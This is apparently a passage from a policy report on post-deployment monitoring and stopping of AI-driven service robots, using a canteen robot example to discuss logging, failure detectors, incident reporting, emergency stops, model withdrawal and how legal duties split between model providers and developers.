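Some rare mistakes will appear only once hundreds of robots are in use, so somebody has to watch for them then. If the canteen robot spills tea on a diner, the catering staff will see it happen but won't know which part of the robot was at fault. The model provider may have the image that the planner misread but not know that anyone was scalded. The developer could connect the spill to the misread image, but only if it kept its own records and somebody told it about the spill.

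### What each party receives

| Form of supply | Model provider | Application developer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Requests, images, sound and the model's replies; not contact forces or the outcome, unless the developer sends them | The same data, plus joint positions, forces and anything else it programs the robot to log | Spills, breakages and injuries, but not their cause |
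| Closed model on the robot | Possibly nothing, unless the software or a contract sends logs back | The model's inputs and commands, but perhaps not its internal calculations | The same |
| Open weights | Nothing, unless a developer chooses to report | Inputs, commands and internal calculations | The same |

Google DeepMind lists no force or touch input for its planner, ER 2. Unless a developer wrote a force reading into the text of a request, the provider would have no direct sign that the gripper had pressed against someone's hand. It could learn that a mug had fallen only if a camera was pointing at the mug and the robot sent the picture.

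Even the video is limited to one frame per second, according to Google's *Robotics with streaming*, which also explains that frames alone do not make the model respond. The developer has to send a short text prompt with the latest frame at regular intervals, which Google calls a "heartbeat". A mug takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table to the floor, so the whole fall could happen between two frames.

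Google DeepMind says the VLA that runs on the robot also receives readings from the robot's joints. A robot without an internet connection can store its logs and upload them later, but only if somebody has programmed it to and the contract specifies who may read them.

### What Google may do with the recordings

Google receives enough data from the hosted planner to find some repeated mistakes, such as confusing steak knives with spoons, but its terms restrict using the data for this purpose. For paid services, Google does not use customers' requests or the model's replies to improve its products. It logs them for a limited time, only to detect breaches of its prohibited-use policy and to make legally required disclosures.

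Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives the period as 55 days. Automated systems scan the use of Google's models for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, and authorised employees may review what the systems flag. The systems are unlikely to flag a reply that labels a steak knife as a spoon. Google also collects technical details such as error reports and performance metrics, which could show that the software had crashed but probably not that it had misidentified the knife.

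The terms for free services are looser. Google may use the content to improve its products, and human reviewers may read it, so Google tells developers not to submit personal information. A developer whose robot films a full canteen would find that hard to obey. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, the stricter data terms apply to free services too, and developers must use the paid services for any product they offer to users there.

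These limits protect the diners, but they also rule out much of the searching for faults that supporters of provider duties want. A law that required Google to look for dangerous mistakes across its customers' robots would need to permit that use of the images and forbid others, such as advertising.

Developers can volunteer evidence of how their robots behave in use. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs that belong to the developer and last up to 55 days by default. The developer can save selected logs in a dataset with no set expiry date and share it with Google, which may then use it to train models. A developer could report a misread knife this way. However, the two interfaces that Google lists as logged by default do not include the live-streaming one that suits a robot. Google also asks developers to leave out personal information, so the canteen developer would have to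 crop out or blur the diners first.

The 55-day retention period may be too short for an injury claim. If the developer first learns of a burn from a lawyer's letter three months later, the default logs will be gone. The developer would also have to keep its own copies to meet the one-year period that the Machinery Regulation sets for some safety records. Developers who want less retention can consult Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API*, but they would presumably find even less evidence on Google's servers after an accident.

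Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists user feedback, logs, social media and information from trusted partners among the ways the company monitors its products after launch. The passage on robotics describes rules of behaviour for robots and work with Princeton University on predicting failures without testing hardware, but it does not describe any monitoring of robots at customers' sites.

### The people in the pictures

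Google's terms make the developer responsible for privacy. The developer must notify people near the robot, obtain their consent, and make commercially reasonable efforts to collect less personal data. Google suggests blurring faces and, where feasible, running the robot in places without identifiable people.

If a diner in a canteen at lunchtime refuses consent to the cameras, the robot has to stay away from that person's table, or the diner has to eat elsewhere. European data-protection authorities also generally doubt that employees can consent freely to something their employer wants, because refusing may have consequences. The catering firm may therefore need another legal basis for the cameras, and would still have to collect the consent that Google's terms require.

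Blurring makes incidents harder to investigate, because a blurred image may not show whether the diner was looking at the robot or whether the tea hit her face. As a compromise, the robot could store the original images in encrypted form, overwrite them within minutes unless something goes wrong, and send only blurred ones to the provider. The developer would first have to check that the planner still detects people whose faces are blurred.

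### How well software notices a failure

Nobody can watch the video from 500 canteen robots all day, so developers need software that picks out the moments worth checking. ER 2 can do part of this. According to Google's *Video understanding*, when a developer asks when a task was completed, ER 2 can identify the moment or answer that the task was never completed.

Hansen and Xu report 91.3% accuracy at finding such moments, with an average error of 0.96 seconds, but only 57.4% at identifying which fifth of a task the robot has reached. Random guessing would score 20% on that second measure if all fifths were equally common. They say the model now looks for failures in raw video instead of still pictures, so it can catch spills and slips during a task. These are Google's own results, and both scores measure how well the model tracks progress through a task, so a model could score well and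 still miss an injury.

Academic researchers have built detectors for the VLA layer. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares a new detector with others published between 2024 and 2026, all tested on the open model π0.5. The new detector reads the VLA's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it turns an image into a movement.

To train the detector, they took recordings of successful tasks and labelled each moment with the share of time remaining, 1 − *t*/*T*, where *t* is the time elapsed and *T* is the length of the recording. They then fitted a linear formula that estimates this share from the activations. Suppose clearing a plate normally takes 20 seconds. After 15 seconds, a quarter of the task should remain. If the formula gives 60%, the robot is well behind and the detector raises an alarm.

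The team tested the detectors on 600 simulated runs, half of which failed, and set them so that 5% of the successful runs would cause a false alarm. The team's own detector caught 64% of the failures by the end of the run. The best version of SAFE, a 2025 detector that also learns from recorded failures, caught 77%. Robometer, a much larger model that estimates progress from video, caught 33% as supplied and 72% after further training on the same tasks. Halfway through a run, none of these detectors had caught more than 37% of the failures.

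At those rates, if the canteen robot lifts 1,000 items and mishandles 40, a detector that catches 64% of mistakes would find about 26 and miss 14. It would also raise 48 false alarms over the 960 items handled properly. Staff would have to respond to 74 alarms, about two-thirds of them false, and would probably soon start ignoring them. The developer could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more mistakes.

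Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran 120 trials on a real arm. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen moment of failure as more alarming than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their detector scored 0.80 when the arm put a knife in a bowl, but 0.26 when it poured coffee beans. They suggest that spilled beans fill so little of the image that the model's activations barely change. Spilled tea may be just as hard to detect.

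However, the individual scores are unreliable. When the team trained the detector without any examples of the bean task, its score on that task rose to 0.84, which is hard to explain and may mean that 20 trials per task are too few. The published average is 0.78, but the six task scores average 0.72.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses two other warning signs, neither of which requires recorded failures. The first is a pattern in the model's last layer that is unusual compared with the patterns from its training data. The second is disagreement between successive plans. A VLA issues short, overlapping sequences of movements, and if each new sequence contradicts the one before, the robot is probably behaving erratically. This second check would not catch a smooth, consistent movement towards the wrong object.

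Who can use these detectors depends on how the provider supplies the model. A developer can read the activations of an open VLA, but only the provider can read those of a hosted or sealed model, unless it gives the developer access. The developer could instead use detectors that need only the camera images or the movement commands. In simulation, two image-based detectors scored about 0.88 on tasks they had trained on and 0.66 on new ones. A detector that used the commands scored 0.84 on new tasks, compared with 0.90 for the one that used the activations.

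All of these detectors mainly check whether a task is going wrong. If a robot carries a mug to the trolley on time but knocks a diner's elbow on the way, the task may still look like a success.

### Why a log can differ from what happened

A robot's log contains its sensor measurements and its software's outputs. If the planner misidentifies a knife as a spoon, the log will record a spoon. If the robot then checks its work with the same camera, it may repeat the error and record that it delivered a spoon safely.

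In October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, and its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Investigators could work out the mistake because they had the video and vehicle data as well as the software's classification.

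*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. For the canteen robot, this could be a small protected computer that keeps the last two minutes of data and continuously overwrites anything older. It would save those two minutes and the next 30 seconds whenever there was a hard contact, an emergency stop or a detector alarm, or when a member of staff pressed a button.

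Stanford Law School's proposed record, which includes model versions, proposed actions and motor commands, is a good starting point. The recorder should also keep the original images alongside the planner's descriptions of them, so that an investigator can compare the two. At least one camera should play no part in the robot's decisions, because if a stack of trays blocked the main camera, the log would miss whatever the robot missed. All the parts need a shared clock. If the planner's clock is half a second out, an investigator may conclude that the arm moved before the instruction arrived.

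The recorder should also log whether a model, a fixed program or a remote worker was controlling the robot. It should keep the developer's standing instructions, since changing them can alter the robot's behaviour without a new model version.

Storage is not much of an obstacle. Four compressed video streams at 5 megabits per second each would take up 375 megabytes in two and a half minutes. Position, speed and force readings from 14 joints, taken 500 times a second, would add about 13 megabytes. It is harder to decide who holds the key to the recordings and who may delete them.

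### How companies report crashes of automated vehicles

The most developed precedent for collecting reports of such incidents is crash reporting in the United States. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes under a standing general order. The order applies if a self-driving system, or a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision, was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

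Under the June 2025 version, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those in which somebody dies or goes to hospital. They report less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles monthly. Companies describe the vehicle, automated system, place, speed, conditions, injuries and what happened, and NHTSA publishes much of the data. Manufacturers and operators must do the reporting, so an injured person does not have to know which software was running.

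NHTSA warns that the data has weaknesses. A company whose cars constantly send data back learns of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so closer monitoring can make a company look more dangerous. Early reports may be incomplete or unverified, and two companies may report the same crash. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold parts of a report, including the account of what happened, as confidential business information. The order also does not require companies to report how far their vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

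A company may also leave the most important fact out of its report. Cruise's first reports on the San Francisco crash omitted that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty in 2024, and later that year it admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report. The authorities could establish the omission because there was video, which is a good reason to require recorders on robots as well as written reports from companies.

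### What exists for robots

Robots have no comparable scheme. Regulators learn of some incidents through general workplace and product rules. The AI Act's incident-reporting system will not apply to machinery until 2028, and then only to high-risk AI.

In the United States, OSHA publishes short accounts of the severe injuries that employers report to it, but employers do not have to say which AI model a robot was running. The federal data also leave out most employers in states with their own safety programmes, including California, where many robot companies test their machines.

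Even deaths involving robots are hard to count. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, had to search official records for keywords and found 41 deaths in 26 years, most of them involving stationary industrial robots. The search was possible because officials already try to record every death at work. No one tries as hard to record minor accidents, such as a robot spilling a hot drink.

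Volunteers maintain public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on press reports. The press is more likely to cover incidents that somebody filmed. A burn in the canteen that needed only cold water and a plaster would probably appear in neither OSHA's data nor the press, so the developer of a similar robot in a hospital kitchen would never hear of it.

### Three incidents on video

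Three widely reported incidents from 2025 show how much depends on what the owner discloses. None is known to have involved a general robotics model from an outside provider.

In February, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree lurched towards spectators at a festival in China, and security staff pulled it back. The organisers reportedly called it a robot failure and said the machine had passed safety tests. The video shows how fast and in what direction the robot moved, but not whether the cause was a stumble, a faulty program or a bad command from a person with a controller. Another organiser who had booked the same type of robot could not tell from the video whether to cancel.

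More information came out in July, after another Unitree humanoid thrashed about while hanging from a tether. Cix Liv, chief executive of REK, the robot-fighting company that owned it, said his team had started a whole-body control program while the robot's feet were off the ground. That is a plausible cause, since a program that keeps a robot balanced normally relies on contact with the floor. Other owners could act on this explanation at once by checking for contact before starting the program. But outsiders had only Liv's word for it, because the video could not show which program was running.

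In December, Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, knocked over some water bottles at an event in Miami and fell backwards. Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, reported that just before the fall the robot raised its hands to its head, as if taking off a headset. Many viewers concluded that a remote operator had been steering it and removed the headset too early. If they were right, the fall mainly shows what the robot does when its operator leaves, and is little evidence about Tesla's AI. A log entry showing who was in control would settle the question, but Tesla does not appear to have published one.

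### The monitoring each party could do

The operator can best record the outcome. Catering staff can note the time, press the button that saves the recording, take a photograph and keep the broken mug. They cannot be expected to diagnose the fault, so the form should cover what happened and who was hurt, not which component failed. People at home could do the same with a button and a phone, but they might not want to send anyone a video of their kitchen.

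The developer can do most of the routine work, because it can connect the outcome with the recording. It can run the failure detectors, have a trained person check the alarms, and compare the staff's notes with the logs, which would show how many spills the detectors miss. It can also send each supplier the evidence about its component, with the diners' faces removed. A ten-person company could manage this for 20 robots, but for 500 it would probably need to hire people or pay a monitoring service.

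The robot maker can build the recorder, synchronize its clocks and supply readings from the motors and brakes. It can also make sure the recording survives a loss of power, since the emergency stop may cut the power at the moment an investigator needs to examine.

The model provider's options vary most. A provider that hosts a planner could search its customers' requests for a known mistake, if the law and its own terms allowed that. A provider whose closed model runs on the robot could require developers to send it a short record of each serious incident, without continuous video. The publisher of an open model could at least provide an address for reports and keep a public list of known faults, though it could not make anyone use them.

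A regulator could give all of them one form and one definition of a reportable incident, covering near misses with blades and hot liquids as well as injuries. It should also collect the number of hours or tasks each robot completes, which NHTSA's order does not require. Three reported burns from 100 robots would be alarming after a week of use but much less so after five years.

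## Who can stop a robot

Detecting a dangerous mistake helps only if a person or device can then stop the robot. In the canteen, staff can press the emergency button, and the laser scanner can trigger a "protective stop" when anyone comes too close. The planner can also halt the robot. The developer can stop all its robots remotely, and the model provider can suspend the developer's access or withdraw the model. The times in this table are rough estimates for the canteen robot.

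| Way of stopping | Who controls it | How soon it takes effect | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency button | Anyone within reach, usually the operator's staff | A second or more, because somebody has to notice and react | Ends a movement that is going wrong |
| Automatic protective stop | Robot maker and developer, who build it in | Tenths of a second | Prevents contact |
| The planner's decision to halt | Provider trains the planner; developer connects it to a stop function | About a second or longer if the planner is hosted | Avoids dangers that a scanner cannot recognise |
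| Remote stop of a fleet | Developer, sometimes the robot maker | Seconds to hours, including the time to notice a problem | Prevents the same accident elsewhere |
| Suspended access or withdrawn model | Provider | Minutes to weeks | Takes a faulty version out of use |

Suppose a diner walks towards the robot while it is carrying a steak knife. An employee three metres from the emergency button needs nearly two seconds to walk to it, and the diner covers three metres in the same time. With a wireless button on their belt, the employee wouldn't have to walk but would still need time to notice the danger. Only a device that reacts by itself is likely to protect this diner, so the robot maker and the developer have to build it in before the robot is sold. The provider's powers are more useful for protecting later diners.

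### How much distance a stop needs

Engineers work out how far away a sensor must detect someone by calculating a separation distance. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the standard known as ISO 13855, defines this as the minimum distance that keeps a person from reaching the hazard before the dangerous function ends. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, sets out the current formula, and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a maker of safety equipment, gives the same one:

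S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

*S* is the separation distance. *K* is the person's approach speed, which is 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for a reaching arm. *T* is the time from the sensor's reaction until the danger has ended, including braking. *DDS* is how far a hand or other body part can get past the edge of the detection zone before the sensor reacts. *Z* is an allowance for factors such as measurement errors.

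Response time affects the distance through *K* × *T*. A walking person covers 0.16 metres during a stop that takes 0.1 seconds, and 1.6 metres during one that takes a second. Neither figure includes the robot's own travel.

The sensor's resolution can matter as much as its speed. In DGUV's example, a camera system above a factory robot stops it in 0.3 seconds, during which a person walks 48 centimetres. If the system can detect an upper arm, only a forearm and hand can get through unnoticed, and the full separation distance is 97 centimetres. If it cannot reliably detect an arm, the engineer must assume someone may already be reaching in at full stretch, and the distance grows to 145 centimetres. A robot could not keep that distance in a canteen with 120 centimetres between tables.

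When the robot also moves, the engineer adds the distance it travels to the distance the person travels, as in the earlier packing example. The 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard puts its version of this calculation in a compulsory annex, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026).

The result depends on how fast people are assumed to approach. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) works through the calculation for a small robot arm that reacts in 0.08 seconds and stops in another 0.15. Because the workspace was small, the researchers assumed that people would approach at no more than 0.8 metres per second, so a person could move 18 centimetres before the arm stopped. At normal walking speed, it would be 37 centimetres. A canteen developer who used the lower speed would get a distance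 too short to protect a diner hurrying to the till.

A distance that was safe at installation can also become too short later. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists heat, the load, the floor surface, wear and dirty sensors among the causes. In its worked example, the robot reacts 0.06 seconds later than before, brakes more weakly and measures distance less precisely. The required separation rises by 0.96 metres, to about 2.86 metres, and weaker braking causes 0.70 metres of that increase. A robot two metres from a person, which was far enough before, would now be about 0.86 metres too close. In a canteen, a stack of wet plates and a greasy floor could have the same effect, so the developer has to measure braking with a full load, and measure it again as the robot ages.

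A large fixed zone would stop the robot whenever anybody walked past. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot with a zone that moves with it. Software surrounds each section of the arm with an imaginary sphere and recalculates the spheres every 0.1 seconds, making them larger the faster the arm moves. Safety interventions made production take 11% longer. A similar zone might let the canteen robot work near seated diners if it moved slowly.

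ISO's formula also does not account for people who run, jump or fall. The standard applies only to protecting people aged 14 and over, and it does not cover hazards from ejected solids or liquids, such as hot tea that a robot arm could throw over a diner even if it stopped well short of her.

### When the planner decides to halt

Hansen and Xu found that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is near, but they give no stopping time or distance, so their finding does not show that it can do so in time. Parada explains that the planner triggers "safety tool calls" to bring the robot to a safe stop. Each call is a request, which the developer's program has to receive and carry out by running a stop function that somebody has written and tested.

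Google's streaming interface accepts one video frame per second, so nearly a second may pass before the planner receives the first picture of an approaching diner. If, for example, the network and the planner then take half a second and braking takes 0.3 seconds, the robot may take up to 1.8 seconds to stop, while the diner walks almost 2.9 metres. A faster planner would still have to wait for the next frame. If the connection drops, the request to halt does not reach the robot.

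Google DeepMind warned that this feature was not guaranteed to be safety-rated in an earlier model, and the model card for ER 2 lists no certified failure rate.

The planner may still prevent injuries by acting early. It might delay lifting a mug when a queue is forming, or slow the robot when diners start putting on their coats. A scanner cannot do either, because it reacts only to people inside its zone. A developer can therefore use the planner to make emergency stops less frequent, as long as the scanner can still stop the robot when the planner is wrong.

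Restarting is a separate hazard. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 resumes work by itself once the area is clear, but a diner who crouches behind the trolley to pick up a fork may be hidden from the camera. ISO 13855 requires extra measures against an unexpected restart where somebody's whole body can be inside the protected space. The canteen developer could have an employee press a button before the robot moves again, or fit a second sensor that covers the floor.

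### Layers outside the model

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* argues that no single mechanism can both understand a danger and react to it in time. A filter that prevents collisions cannot detect that handing someone a knife can be dangerous, while a reasoning model may recognise this but is too slow to prevent a collision. Training the robot's main model to behave safely improves its usual behaviour, but if the model still makes a mistake, nothing stops the motors from carrying it out.

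The paper therefore proposes a monitoring layer, which assesses risk, and two gates outside the main model. A "decision gate" examines each plan before the robot starts. If the plan is to carry a knife through a crowd, the gate rejects it, and the planner must produce another plan or ask a person. An "action gate" then checks the movement commands and changes or blocks any that would break a physical limit, for example by swinging the arm too fast. Every command must pass through the gates before it reaches the motors.

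This arrangement would also help with updates, because engineers can test a gate separately from the planner, and some of the test results remain useful when the provider replaces the planner. The developer could buy the gates from another company, and an outside assessor could examine them without access to the provider's model. But the paper supports its design with argument and hypothetical examples, so it does not show how many injuries the gates would prevent.

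The value of these checks depends on how independent they are of the model controlling the robot. If the canteen developer used another Gemini model as the decision gate, both models might mistake a bone-handled knife for a bread stick. The paper warns that even models from different companies can share training data and make the same errors.

Separate software may also depend on the same sensor, as in Stanford Law School's example of the blocked camera. Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes seldom line up, but a blocked camera creates a gap in every safeguard that relies on it. Stanford Law School suggests extra sensors, more cautious behaviour when the view is blocked, or physical limits on the workspace. In the canteen, the laser scanner is partly independent because it does not use the camera. However, it cannot recognise a knife, so the robot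 should stop handling cutlery whenever the camera's view is blocked.

If every gate applies its strictest rule, the robot may reject reasonable plans and stop needlessly, which can make it unusable. The paper proposes that the gates coordinate. The decision gate would approve a plan if the action gate can enforce enough clearance, and the action gate could keep the robot to gentle movements while a slow decision gate is still working. But coordination makes the gates less independent, and engineers would have to test them together.

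Staff may also work around a robot that stops too often. For example, a catering employee who has to restart the robot 20 times during lunch might cover its scanner. In DGUV's studies, some people kept well away from a detection zone, while others planned efficient routes and accepted setting it off if they lost little time. DGUV recommends fitting the zone closely to the hazard, partly because this gives people less reason to bypass it.

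### When stopping causes the injury

Machine engineers distinguish between cutting the power immediately, bringing the machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power, and halting it with the power still on. An immediate cut suits a circular saw, provided the blade stops quickly. The canteen robot would stay upright on its wheeled base if its power were cut, but its arms could sink and its gripper could drop the mug. The robot maker can prevent this by fitting brakes that engage, and a gripper that stays closed, when the power fails.

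A walking humanoid has to keep its motors working to stay upright. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) studies a humanoid behind a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it. The robot's stopping time depends on its balancing software and the phase of its step. If the robot is walking towards the person, their speeds also add up. The researchers used the longest stopping time they measured and restricted the robot's route and speed.

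They conclude that engineers can evaluate the sensor and the safety controller by established methods, but they do not claim that the complete humanoid is certified or that a failure rate for the robot's own reaction has been validated. A buyer could therefore have a humanoid with a highly reliable stop signal but no comparable assurance about how its legs would respond.

Sometimes the safest response is to keep moving for a few seconds. In an example from *Modular Safety Guardrails*, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze with the pan in its hand. With coordinated safety gates, the robot slows down, increases its clearance from the child from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, and puts the pan down further away. These distances are illustrative, and the plan works only if the robot tracks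 the child correctly. An immediate stop is easier to certify because it does not depend on that tracking.

The developer has to choose how the robot responds to a stop command during each task. A robot carrying a mug might lower it onto the nearest clear surface and then stop, while one carrying a knife might stop its base at once and keep the blade pointed down. Anyone who sends a stop command, including the provider, depends on the developer having programmed these responses.

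### Stopping every robot at once

A remote stop is most useful after the first accident. If 500 canteen robots share a planner that mistakes knives for spoons a total of five times a day, and they all work during the same two-hour lunch, the mistake happens about every 24 minutes. A developer that can halt all the robots within ten minutes of a report may prevent several more mistakes that day. A regulator that suspended the robots' licence would probably rely on the same remote stop.

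The developer can often send a gentler command, such as "finish this item and then park". It could also forbid only the dangerous task, so the robots leave knives alone but keep collecting plates. The developer has to prepare this restriction before an emergency, and the planner must not be able to override it.

The connection used to stop robots remotely can be dangerous. An intruder with a stolen password could halt every robot during lunch, perhaps leaving some in front of fire exits. If the connection also accepts movement commands, the intruder could do more harm. A developer can reduce the risk by using a channel that accepts only stop commands and requiring somebody on site to restart each robot. After a false alarm, however, people would have to restart all 500 robots in person.

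People authorised to send a stop command might misuse it, for example by switching off a caterer's robots over an unpaid bill. Stanford Law School recommends that contracts assign the authority to suspend operation. Those contracts should also list the permitted reasons for a suspension and keep payment disputes separate from safety stops.

The developer must decide what a robot does when it loses its network connection. If it keeps working, an urgent stop command could fail to reach it. If it halts immediately, a network fault could stop the whole fleet. As a compromise, the robot could put down what it is holding, move out of the way and wait. The scanner and emergency button must work without a network whichever option the developer chooses.

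Relying on remote staff can create a similar bottleneck. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said its cars could treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and that a surge in these requests caused delays. One supervisor may be enough for 50 canteen robots on an ordinary day, but not when all 50 need help at once. Stanford Law School says a nominal supervisor offers little protection if they have no practical way to intervene.

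### Withdrawing a model

The provider of a hosted model can withdraw it from every customer on the same day. Google released the planner Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 on 14 April 2026 and announced on 30 July that it would shut it down on 31 August. The model was available for 139 days, less than the 150 days one robot would need for the 30,000-task trial described earlier. Developers using its predecessor, ER 1.5, had only 16 days' notice. Both were preview versions, which partly explains the short notice, but ER 2 is also a preview.

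Google retired these planners after releasing replacements and did not describe either shutdown as a safety recall. The shutdowns show that a provider can withdraw a hosted planner everywhere, but not how quickly it would identify a dangerous one and decide to act. In an emergency, the provider might have no time to give notice, so every robot that depends on a hosted planner needs to be able to reach a safe state without it.

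Withdrawing an old model can also leave developers with nothing to go back to. If somebody discovered in October that ER 2 confused knives with spoons, the obvious temporary fix would be to return to ER 1.6, but Google had already shut it down. This is another reason for a provider to keep the previous version available for a time, unless that version is itself dangerous.

Google replaces old versions of some of its general models without any action from the customer. In October 2026, it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, includes a notice that requests for Gemini 4 Argon would go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, about two months after Argon's general release. Google warned that Carbon might take longer to answer complex requests.

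Automatic replacement keeps a chatbot running, but it could suddenly leave a robot that used one of these models as its planner with a slower one that nobody had tested on that robot. For ER 1.6, Google told developers to change the model's name in their programs. If a developer missed that message, the robot would probably stop working, which is inconvenient but safer than running it on an untested planner.

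A provider cannot withdraw a model in this way once the weights are on the robot. Google DeepMind's On-Device 2 can run without a network, so a robot using it might never receive a message to stop. The provider would have to ask the developer to install an update or send somebody to the site. If the weights are open, the publisher can take down the download page and warn the public, but existing copies will still work. The developer then has to recall its robots, using its own records of which customers have which version.

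Developers could make such recalls easier by having each robot check a public list of withdrawn models before it starts work. If its version was on the list, the robot would not start. This would work for both open and closed models, and it would not interrupt a robot in the middle of a task. Somebody would have to maintain the list and protect it from false entries, and an employee would have to load the latest copy onto any robot without a connection.

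## Whether a duty on one party makes the others do less

Companies respond to each other's legal duties as well as to their own. If the law holds the canteen developer responsible for the whole robot, the model provider may spend less on making its planner safe, because it knows the developer has to make up the difference. The robot becomes more dangerous if the provider's cutbacks reduce safety by more than the developer's extra work improves it.

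*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a small economic model to show how a duty on one party could lead another to do less. The model is what economists call a game, which specifies the players, the order in which they choose and what each earns. The players are a company that makes a general-purpose AI model (the model provider in this report) and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use (the application developer).

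### How a weak rule can lower safety

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot's safety is a single score, the sum of what the provider and the developer contribute. Without any rule, the provider contributes 4 and the developer 3, so the robot scores 7. A regulator then forbids the developer to sell a robot that scores below 6. The provider can cut its contribution to 1, because the developer must add the missing 5 before it can sell the robot. If the provider does this, the score falls to 6. If the regulator instead requires the provider to contribute 4 and the finished robot to reach 8, the developer adds 4 and the score rises to 8.

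Before the rule, the provider had no reason to cut back. If it had, the developer would still have added only 3, and the robot would have scored 4 and earned less for both companies.

In the simplest version of the actual game, the regulator moves first and announces a minimum for the provider's model, the finished product or both. The provider then decides how safe to make its model. The developer sees the result and either adds more safety or gives up. If either company gives up, neither earns anything. Otherwise they share the revenue, which grows with the product's safety. Their profits are:

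Provider: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Developer: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

β₀ is the safety level of the provider's model and β₁ is that of the finished product, so the developer adds β₁ − β₀. Each unit of safety brings in revenue *r*, of which the provider receives the share δ. The costs depend on c₀ and c₁, and the squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

Economists solve such a game backwards, starting with the developer, who moves last. The developer adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which happens at (1 − δ)r/2c₁. The provider anticipates this and adds δr/2c₀. If the companies split the revenue equally and *r*, c₀ and c₁ are all 1, each adds 0.25. The product's total safety is then 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875 after costs.

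Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.49. If the provider contributes nothing, the developer has to supply all 0.49 and earns only 0.0049. That is still a profit, so the developer complies. The provider earns 0.245 for no work, more than it earned before, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

The fall in safety can be larger. With the same formulas, the provider gains by doing nothing whenever the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5, so a minimum just above 0.375 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the provider does better to carry on as before. A minimum above 0.5, the level the companies would have reached anyway, cannot reduce safety if they stay in business, because the developer has to meet it.

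Letting the companies renegotiate their shares once they know the rule does not help either. Laufer and colleagues work through a case in which the companies choose the split with the highest combined profit. The provider takes about 88% of the revenue and does half the work, but safety still ends up at 0.49.

### Rules that bind both companies

Suppose the rules require the provider's model to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1. Each company then contributes 0.5. Compared with having no rules, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, a third more.

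The companies could not have relied on a promise to do this voluntarily. Once the provider had done its part, the developer would have earned more by adding 0.25 instead of the 0.5 it had promised. The provider would have foreseen this and done less itself. A rule that binds both companies gives each confidence that the other will do its share.

A strict rule on the developer alone can also raise safety. Under the formulas, a product required to reach a safety level of 1 still reaches it when the provider has no duty. But the provider contributes only about 0.29, just enough to keep the developer from giving up, and the developer makes no profit. A real company with no profit might close after its first unexpected bill. In this example, the main benefit of also placing a duty on the provider is that the developer is more likely to stay in business, rather than that diners are safer.

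In the published version, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026), the companies also choose how well the product performs. The paper proves that, with costs of this form, some weak rule on the developer will backfire whenever both companies would have invested in safety and performance without regulation. A rule on the provider alone does not backfire.

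The danger may still be small. Across 49,686 simulated versions of the game, the rules that backfired fell within a narrow range and reduced safety only modestly, while a wider range of rules benefited both companies. Laufer and colleagues present these results as possibilities, not as measurements of any law's effects or direct advice to lawmakers.

### Where robots differ from the game

In the game, the developer can replace any safety work the provider leaves out. Laufer illustrates the same assumption in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* with an imagined law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers. A cook can throw away fish that smells bad but can't see pesticide on a lettuce. Similarly, the canteen developer can fit a laser scanner in case the planner fails to stop for people, but it can't retrain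 a planner that overlooks knives. It would have to add another model or stop the robot from handling cutlery.

When only the provider can do a job, the effect of a rule imposed on the developer depends on what the regulator checks. If the robot had to recognise 999 knives out of 1,000, a provider that neglected knife recognition would lose its income from the developer, who could not sell the robot. But if the regulator checked only the scanner and the brakes, the robot would pass even if the provider neglected knife recognition. European law is closer to the second case, because no robot standard sets a pass mark for recognising knives.

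The regulator in the game can also measure safety exactly, so even a rule that backfires guarantees the minimum. Regulators of real robots cannot measure safety this well when failures are rare, because it takes tens of thousands of trials. A developer short of money could satisfy an inspector with a few hundred trials on tidy tables, even if the robot's real safety were below the minimum.

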